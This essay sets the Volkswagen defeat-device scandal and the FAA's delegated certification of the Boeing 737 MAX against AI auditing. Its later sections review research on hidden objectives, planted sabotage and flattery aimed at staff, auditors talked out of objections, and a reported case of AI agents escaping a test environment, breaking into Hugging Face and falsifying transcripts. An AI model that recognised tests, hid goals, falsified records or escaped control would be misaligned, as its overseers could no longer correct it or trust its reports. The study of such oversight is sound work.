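Madoff only had to describe his trades, but a carmaker had to show regulators that its cars could pass a test. From model year 2009, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American emissions test but polluted far above the legal limit on the road.

### How a diesel car got its certificate

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California required another from its own regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The manufacturer ran the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and followed a published sequence of speeds. It measured the exhaust and sent the EPA the results. Nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, were the hardest pollutants to control in diesels. The legal limit for Volkswagen's cars was 0.07 grams per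 mile.

The manufacturer also had to describe and justify every feature that changed how the pollution controls worked. If a feature weakened them in normal driving without a permitted reason, such as preventing damage to the vehicle, it was a "defeat device", and the EPA would refuse the certificate.

Regulators did little testing once the cars were on sale. Manufacturers ran the main programme of follow-up tests themselves, and the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Neither set of tests found a problem with Volkswagen's diesels. The European system relied more on government testing before cars went on sale, and it also missed the deception.

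John German works for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation. In University of Michigan LSA's interview *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*, he said regulators need a test they can repeat exactly for every car, but the same repeatable conditions allowed Volkswagen to cheat.

The EPA knew that manufacturers might use defeat devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) lists cases going back to the 1970s, including one against Volkswagen in 1973 and others against seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998. John German had thought that the cost of the 1998 cases, about $1 billion, would deter anyone else from trying.

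### Software that recognised the test

In a plea agreement with the Department of Justice in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted how it had cheated. While it was developing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006, supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. Engineers therefore wrote software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the published test sequence. The pollution controls worked properly during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States.

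Some engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Although employees expose many of the corporate frauds that come to light, nobody at Volkswagen told American regulators about this one until August 2015.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was treating ordinary driving as a test and staying in test mode, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen later put this change into older cars through a software update that it described as an improvement.

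More tests of the same kind would hardly have helped the EPA. If the software recognises each test with probability *r*, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the cheating is *r*^*n*. If *r* is 99.9%, fifty tests would have about a 5% chance of exposing the cheating, and 500 tests about 39%. These figures are too high, because software that recognises a fixed sequence once will probably recognise it every time. If the regulator could vary the test enough to bring *r* down to 50%, seven tests would have a 99% chance of exposing the cheating.

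### Three cars on the road

European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were practical. It expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean because American rules were stricter.

The International Council on Clean Transportation hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars. One of the engineers, Thiruvengadam, writes in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that the award was about $69,000, little more than a third of the budget they had proposed.

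He also says that luck played a major role. The original selection included a Mercedes, but the rental agency sold it before the road tests began. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the engineers had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida but moved to California to find suitable cars. They could use the Air Resources Board's laboratory there for comparison.

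In spring 2013 they fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove five routes, including a highway, city streets and a mountain road. They also tested the two Volkswagens on the laboratory's rollers. The table compares the nitrogen oxide emissions reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) with the legal limit.

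| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | – | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it had in the laboratory.

German told LSA Magazine (2016) that he first thought the car was faulty. The engineers suspected their equipment, but they got the same results each time they recalibrated it. They had good evidence against both explanations. A scan of the cars' computers had found no fault codes, and the portable and laboratory equipment gave similar readings when both measured the Passat. Cold starts, which usually raise emissions, could not explain the results either, because the laboratory test included one and the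 road tests began with warm engines.

But the results did not show that anyone had cheated. Diesels often emit more on the road than in the laboratory, especially when they accelerate hard or climb, and even the BMW was far over the limit in the mountains. The Passat met the limit at a steady speed on some flat stretches of highway. Thompson and colleagues referred to the cars only as A, B and C, and warned against generalising from three vehicles. Thiruvengadam later stressed that the team "did not find any defeat devices" and could not have identified one from so little data.

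### From a strange result to an admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the engineers submitted their final report on 15 May. The ICCT sent the findings to Volkswagen, the EPA and the Air Resources Board. Volkswagen formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

For more than a year, Volkswagen offered false explanations and supposed repairs. In October 2014 its employees told the Air Resources Board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software and assured both regulators that this would fix the problem.

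In May 2015 the Air Resources Board obtained some of the recalled cars and tested them again. Their emissions had fallen but were still above the limit. The board and the EPA also asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which would have stopped Volkswagen from selling them in the United States.

Until then, giving another false explanation had done Volkswagen little harm and gained it more time. Now it needed an explanation that the regulators would accept. For a meeting on 19 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that still concealed the defeat device, but one employee disobeyed and told the Air Resources Board that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. On 3 September, nearly 16 months after the engineers' report, a supervisor admitted to both regulators that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device. The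 EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

The retest showed that the recall had not worked, and the threat to block sales made further delay expensive. We can't tell how much longer Volkswagen would have held out if the employee had followed the script.

German finds it incomprehensible that Volkswagen did not use the recall to quietly remove the defeat device. The plea agreement suggests that Volkswagen kept it because the engine could not meet the limit without it, and because engineers believed that running in test mode for too long had damaged the exhaust systems. A year after the admission, Volkswagen still had no way to fix the cars.

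### Asking and testing

The same regulators asked about Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels and only later tested them for cheating. In January 2015 the Air Resources Board refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that had developed the engine, confirmed that these cars did not have the same problem. Audi's employees gave a false assurance on 24 March, and the board approved the cars the next day, relying on the suspect's answer as the SEC had with Madoff.

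After the September admission, the EPA began testing all 2015 and 2016 diesel cars for defeat devices. In a letter to Volkswagen, the California Air Resources Board (2015) said it had tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with a new screening method alongside the standard tests. By 2 November, about six weeks after the first public notice, the EPA had enough evidence to accuse Volkswagen of cheating with the larger engines too. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi conceded on 19 November that the cars had a defeat device.

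The regulators had an advantage by then, because they knew what kind of cheating to look for and whom to suspect. In March they had known only that the smaller diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but that was already a good reason to measure the larger cars on the road before accepting Audi's assurance.

### What the outsiders needed to know

The West Virginia engineers did not need to understand Volkswagen's software to find the deception. They would have had little chance of finding it by reading the code, which Volkswagen kept secret. Even someone with access might have overlooked the cheating program, which a Volkswagen engineer called "the acoustic function" in a 2006 email.

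A month after the scandal broke, German still did not know how the software recognised a test. The possible clues he listed included the temperature, the tyre pressure and the fact that two of the wheels do not turn on the rollers. The engineers did not need to know which clue mattered, because they measured the exhaust during ordinary driving, which did not reproduce the conditions of the test that Volkswagen had prepared the cars to pass.

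The engineers knew much less than Volkswagen about how its engines worked, but they were experts at measuring exhaust and had no obvious disadvantage in that skill. Thiruvengadam says their years of experience led them to their conclusions and their reputation made others listen. A novice might have blamed the equipment for the strange readings and stopped there.

They also could not have forced Volkswagen to explain the results. The Air Resources Board had the legal power to do so, and it had its own laboratory and enough staff to pursue the question for more than a year. But Volkswagen had been selling these cars for several years before anyone noticed, and the study that led to the discovery had a different purpose. The case is good evidence that an unexpected test can expose this kind of cheating, but it doesn't show that regulators usually run one in time.

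Measuring the outcome may not settle whether a firm broke the rules, either. After the scandal, the governments of Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Many manufacturers admitted that their cars reduced the pollution controls in some conditions, but claimed that European rules allowed this. German considers most of their engineering justifications bogus, but the rules did not define even basic terms such as "normal use".

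A test also stops being unexpected if regulators keep repeating it. Carder and colleagues suggest using "surprise" driving sequences or changing the sequence periodically. They also suggest measuring emissions on the road, which regulators already required for heavy-duty diesels.

Cars are relatively easy to test in this way because their software does not adapt to a new test by itself. Volkswagen's engineers had to write and install each improvement, whereas an AI model might recognise an unfamiliar test without anyone programming it to. Instruments can also measure exhaust directly. An auditor could similarly run a frontier model's code on unexpected inputs, but could not measure a hidden goal this way.

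## Aviation regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the design of new airliners in the United States, relies on help from the manufacturers it oversees, unlike the engineers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust. It has to judge flight controls, engines, wiring and software, and it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. Regulators call this delegation, and it lets an overseer fill gaps in its expertise with experts from the company it oversees.

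Delegation failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what Boeing and the FAA knew before two of these aircraft crashed. The staff used about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. They had hindsight and were harsh on both organisations, but much of their evidence comes from emails that Boeing employees wrote years before the crashes.

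### How the FAA borrowed Boeing's experts

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a new system, fully introduced in 2009, in which it authorises a whole company, and the company chooses and manages the engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers. It paid their salaries, much as the plants in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this arrangement partly because its specialists were getting too many questions.

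The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an expert review that the FAA commissioned after the crashes. Only 24 were engineers, so each had more than 60 representatives to oversee. Only six of the engineers were senior, and some were new and had little experience judging whether an aircraft is safe.

The FAA intended to delegate familiar or low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 but 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. It at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too.

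### From a simulator test to certification

Boeing put larger engines on an existing model of the 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose could pitch up too far, and in one required test manoeuvre the control column went slack when it should have resisted smoothly.

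Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily.

In November 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to test how a pilot would respond if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated when it shouldn't. The test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf knew about it. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX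 found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the previous 737 before they flew the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a representative agreed.

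In December 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speeds, so that the aircraft would meet the rules on handling near a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing did not then analyse what would happen if parts of the redesigned system failed. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS used only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react.

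Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who made the decision did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | Did it know about the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training, and the request to remove MCAS from the manual | No |
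| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's representatives, to whom it had delegated MCAS | No |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | Yes, but it did not tell the other offices |

During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust it to fly steadily). A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concerns on to the FAA.

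### Two crashes of an approved aircraft

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months.

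Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reached a compatible conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021). It found that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Yet the FAA had followed its established protocol, as Dowling (2021) reports in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*. An audit of whether the FAA was following its own procedures would therefore probably have missed the problem.

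### Why the FAA missed it

The most worrying facts about MCAS were easy to understand, which counts against the explanation that the FAA lacked expertise. An engineer doesn't need to match Boeing's expertise to see the danger in software that relies on one sensor and that a test pilot took ten seconds to counter. An FAA employee did say in an internal survey that meetings with Boeing felt like going to a knife fight with "Nerf weapons", but the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. That is a guess made with hindsight, and the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign but apparently didn't see how dangerous it was.

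The reviewers also suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked technical insight because they were not involved enough. Delegating work to experts can therefore make up for an overseer's lack of skill but leave the overseer knowing less about the work. An overseer that relies on the experts' explanations, as a weak AI auditor might rely on a stronger model's, learns only about the problems the experts choose to mention.

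Withheld information explains the oversight failure better than a lack of expertise does. Boeing's representatives knew enough to ask the right questions about MCAS in 2015 and 2016, but their colleagues explained the concerns away, and the questions never left the company.

Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share the documents describing the simulator test. The committee accepted that some of the representatives had broken no rule by staying silent. If each of the four who knew about the test had an independent 50% chance of telling the FAA, all four would have stayed silent only about 6% of the time. Their silence more likely had a common cause, and an obvious possibility is that they had no duty to report.

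But a duty to report might not have been enough. The approved design required an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing complained to a supplier that this alert did not work on most of the fleet. A representative still agreed to put off the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft. It did not tell the FAA or its customers about the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

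Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting. It wrote in September 2020 that the participants had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that, according to the same record, Boeing would use that name internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

Pressure may help to explain why the representatives did not go further. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to believe they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check had disappeared. However, the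 committee does not show that fear silenced the particular people who asked about MCAS.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in other cases. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, thought the MAX's rudder cable was not protected enough from fragments if an engine broke apart. Management approved the design anyway, reasoning that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures. In 2019, managers took a week to reverse the specialists' rejection of a change to the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. These decisions suggest that an objection to MCAS might also have failed, but they do not explain why the FAA approved it, because the agency's specialists knew too little about the redesign to object.

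A warning could stop MCAS only if a representative noticed the problem, told the FAA, reached the right office and persuaded its managers. If each step had an 80% chance of success, all four would have succeeded only 41% of the time. More skilled representatives would have improved only the first step, which had already succeeded.

### The case for delegation

Boeing's engineers know its aircraft far better than a regulator's staff could, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate work to manufacturers for the same reason. Delegation should also free the regulator's few specialists to examine the riskiest parts of a design.

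Flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating this work. The agency calculated in August 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when there were more than ten million flights a year. This record would be very hard to explain if delegation regularly let dangerous designs through.

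But the record leaves out both MAX crashes, because neither airline was American, and it also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Most of the aircraft flying in those years were presumably first approved before companies began choosing their own representatives. The record is therefore better evidence for delegation in general than for the newer system. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the newer system, and the FAA grounded both.

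The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 after battery fires. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel, but managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which decided the batteries did not need an enclosure. After the fires, the FAA required one.

Some people saw the risk before the MAX crashed. In 2015, the Inspector General found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe designs. They thought it was against human nature to expect a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own designs correctly.

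### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each representative a company chooses, and managers who interfere with a representative's work can face fines. The law directly addresses Boeing's silence about MCAS and some of the pressure on representatives.

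The DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 further recommendations two months later. The FAA accepted them all and said it had "already made substantial progress" on reform, as Shepardson (2021) reports in *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*. The Inspector General's office thought it was still "not clear" that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's delegated unit. The FAA also still had too few engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

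The FAA now seems to do more of the critical design work itself. In August 2026, it approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and other new or safety-critical areas. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts.

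The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years in May 2025. It has also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue the certificates every other week. Boeing and the agency reported similar production quality over the next eight months, so the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all certificates for the two models from 20 July 2026.

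Having the FAA and Boeing take turns issuing certificates is a sensible way to test a delegate, because both check similar aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and it may become less careful now that the comparison has ended. Similar results could also mean that both missed the same defects. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself in January 2024, when a panel flew off a MAX in midair, an accident Funk (2026) mentions in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The test also covered only how well Boeing builds an approved design, whereas MCAS was faulty by design.

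## How a weak AI auditor differs from a human one

The FAA never had enough engineers to check all of Boeing's work. An AI developer could run thousands of copies of an auditor at once, and none of them would get tired. But the copies may all make the same mistake.

### Reading everything

Suppose a frontier model has left signs of misconduct in 3 of 100,000 transcripts. People who read 1,000 of these at random have about a 3% chance of opening any of the three. An AI auditor can read all 100,000. If it has an independent 60% chance of recognising each bad transcript, it will catch at least one 94% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it will also flag about 100 transcripts that contain no misconduct, which people could check, but with a rate of 5% it will flag about 5,000.

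A recent incident suggests how much this could help. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and has an interest in showing that its current safeguards work.

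The auditor also needs accurate records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better forgeries. An auditor that reads every page of a forged record can still be misled, much as the examiners who read Madoff's documents were.

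People may still have to read many transcripts when an AI does the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that the company built to audit other models. One of them held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looked for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts for a person to review.

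### Running the same situation again

Most current models start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an AI auditor can ask a model a question and then ask it again in a new conversation with one detail changed. An examiner could not do this with Madoff, because he would have remembered the first question.

Researchers trained some of the models in *AuditBench* to give Anthropic's staff enthusiastic feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor can submit the same work twice, changing only the user's apparent employer, and compare the answers. Because models' answers vary at random, the auditor should repeat this several times. If a model praises bad work 30% of the time for Anthropic's staff and 2% of the time for others, then in 20 attempts of each kind the auditor will see such praise an average of six times for staff and less than once for others.

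The difficult part is working out which detail to change. The auditing agent usually missed the model's flattery when it could only chat with the model. It did better with a tool that got the model to write messages a user might send. The model had seen Anthropic researchers in its training examples, so it wrote messages as if from them. The agent sent these back and noticed the flattery.

Reruns also let developers test the auditor itself. A regulator can't test a checklist by having one inspector audit the same factory with and without it, because the inspector would already know the answer the second time. An AI auditor can start from the same position each time, so researchers can give some copies a new tool and see whether they find more than the others. *AuditBench* ran its agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

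All of this depends on access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, but they could not send questions to the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So they could not test whether the agents would have behaved differently in slightly different circumstances.

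Reruns may also get harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warns that future systems might store memories in a form people can't read, or keep learning between sessions. To repeat a situation exactly, an auditor would then need the developers to have saved a complete copy of the system from just before it happened.

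### Looking inside the model

Investigators had to use emails and interviews to reconstruct what Boeing's engineers were thinking. An AI auditor can get a complete record of a model's internal activity, known as its activations. These are long lists of numbers, so the auditor needs tools to interpret them.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested how much human auditors benefit from greater access to a model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever an automated scoring system would reward, including things the system rewarded by mistake, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. Three had the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and all three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model, and it failed.

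Four teams provide only weak evidence about success rates, and some teams may have been more skilled than others. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. Training data is more like a company's files than a view into someone's mind, and a human inspector could read a sample of it.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to one of its auditing agents, with tools for examining the training data and the activations. The agent found the hidden goal in only 13% of single runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

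Pooling clearly helped, but less than it would have if the runs were independent. If each run had a 13% chance of success, just four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. The copies probably missed the goal for similar reasons, or the combined process failed to recognise some of the right answers. The results may also be slightly inflated, because Anthropic used this same challenge while developing the agent.

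In *AuditBench*, tools for looking inside the model helped less than the best tools, which sent it a wide variety of prompts. The agent could make up to ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. With only ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this to more than 50%. Internal tools mainly helped with models that were easier to audit, although there were exceptions. In one group of models, a tool that describes activations raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for a hidden opposition to AI regulation.

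The tool often produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. The agent might try a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or it might follow a false lead. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. A restricted assistant might well be worse at drawing the right conclusion, so giving it good tools would not be enough to make it a good auditor.

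### Turning activations into text

Newer tools make the evidence easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the audited model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which should discourage the first copy from leaving out important information.

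Auditing agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model better with this tool than with the comparison tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. That would help an outside auditor when the developer won't share the data.

However, training rewards accurate reconstruction, which a description could help with even if it is false or incomplete. The description also comes from a modified copy of the model under investigation. This is a little like the FAA learning about MCAS from Boeing's own staff, although Boeing's staff faced no reconstruction test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with independent methods, and an auditor would need to check any serious accusation the same way.

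Anthropic already relies on such tools to some extent. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has moved away from trying to explain models completely and now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from full explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

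Internal inspection is therefore an advantage over human auditing, but so far a modest one. Taylor and colleagues say developers are starting to use simple methods in production, while the more advanced methods are not mature enough for most decisions where safety is at stake. Human auditors can use these tools too, but an AI auditor can apply them to far more conversations.

### People and AI auditors together

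A human auditor can also direct an AI one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless models. Together they identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

This result is encouraging but very limited. An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in eight. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test shows only that the audit can catch a model that doesn't try to hide its sabotage. That is a useful minimum, but a frontier model that wanted to deceive its developers would presumably try to hide it.

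### Shared blind spots

Many AI models learn from the same text and go through similar training, so an auditor may believe the same false things as the model it audits. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually do so on 91% of questions, their agreement covers half of the distance from chance to perfect:

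(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The paper's own measure also takes into account whether the models choose the same wrong answer, and how confident they are.

Nine AI judges marked other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

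Excluding the judge's own family does not solve the problem, because models from different developers also make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. This could mean that auditors and audited models will share more blind spots as AI improves.

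This finding may not apply directly to a restricted assistant. The trend comes from models of similar ability, while the assistant would be weaker than the frontier model and might have learned from quite different data. The questions were multiple-choice, so we can learn little from them about whether two models would overlook the same sabotage in a long piece of work. The result is also a correlation, so similarity may not be what made the judges generous.

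The paper also gives developers a reason to deliberately make the assistant different from the frontier model. In a separate experiment, strong models learned more from a weaker model's answers when the two tended to make different mistakes. An assistant that differs from the frontier model might likewise notice the frontier model's mistakes. Human auditors may still differ from it the most, which is a reason to keep some even if an AI auditor has a higher detection rate.

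### Talking an auditor out of an objection

SEC staff noticed contradictions in what Madoff told them and then accepted his explanations. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026) tested whether AI auditors do the same. In each of 150 cases, one AI model made a decision under a company policy without quite enough evidence to justify it. A second model audited the decision, and in most versions of the test the first model could reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

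In one type of case, the first model proposed approving an AI product that had passed its overall test but had done badly for some small-business customers. The policy required the company to disclose this weakness or have an approved plan to deal with it. The auditor correctly objected. The first model conceded that the evidence was incomplete, but suggested approving the product with a disclosure and doing more tests later. In about one case in eight, the auditor changed its verdict to approval.

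An auditor failed the test if it objected, received no new evidence, and then approved the decision anyway. This happened in 12% of cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not mistake a polished explanation for evidence reduced the rate to 4%. When the first model could not reply, none of the 25 auditors wrongly approved the decision.

These numbers are small. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would produce no failures about 4% of the time. The evidence that the reminder helps is weaker still. Even in groups of 50, failure rates of 12% and 4% would mean six failures and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

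The design also makes banning replies look better than it is. The evidence was insufficient in every case, so the auditor was always right to object. In real audits, some objections are mistaken, and the audited party may be the only one who can explain why. Banning replies would stop auditors from being talked out of correct objections, but it would also leave their mistaken ones uncorrected.

Strange Loop Canon suggests a rule in between. An auditor that has objected to missing evidence could approve the decision only if the evidence arrives, or if the auditor explains why it no longer considers that evidence necessary. This rule is open to objection, according to the article, because a new analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. New evidence is also hard to define in advance for every case.

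After the reminder, all the remaining failures were in cases about AI products, particularly when the first model could see the auditor's full reasoning and reply to the exact point in doubt. Developers could hide that reasoning from the first model. They could also show the evidence to a fresh copy of the auditor that has not read the explanation, and investigate if the two copies disagree. A human inspector is much harder to reset in this way, because people can't easily forget a conversation with a persuasive manager.

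AI auditors, like people, can therefore be too easily persuaded, but developers can do more to reduce this weakness in AI. It may be worse in small models, since most of the small models that Carro and colleagues tested became less accurate after reading a debate.

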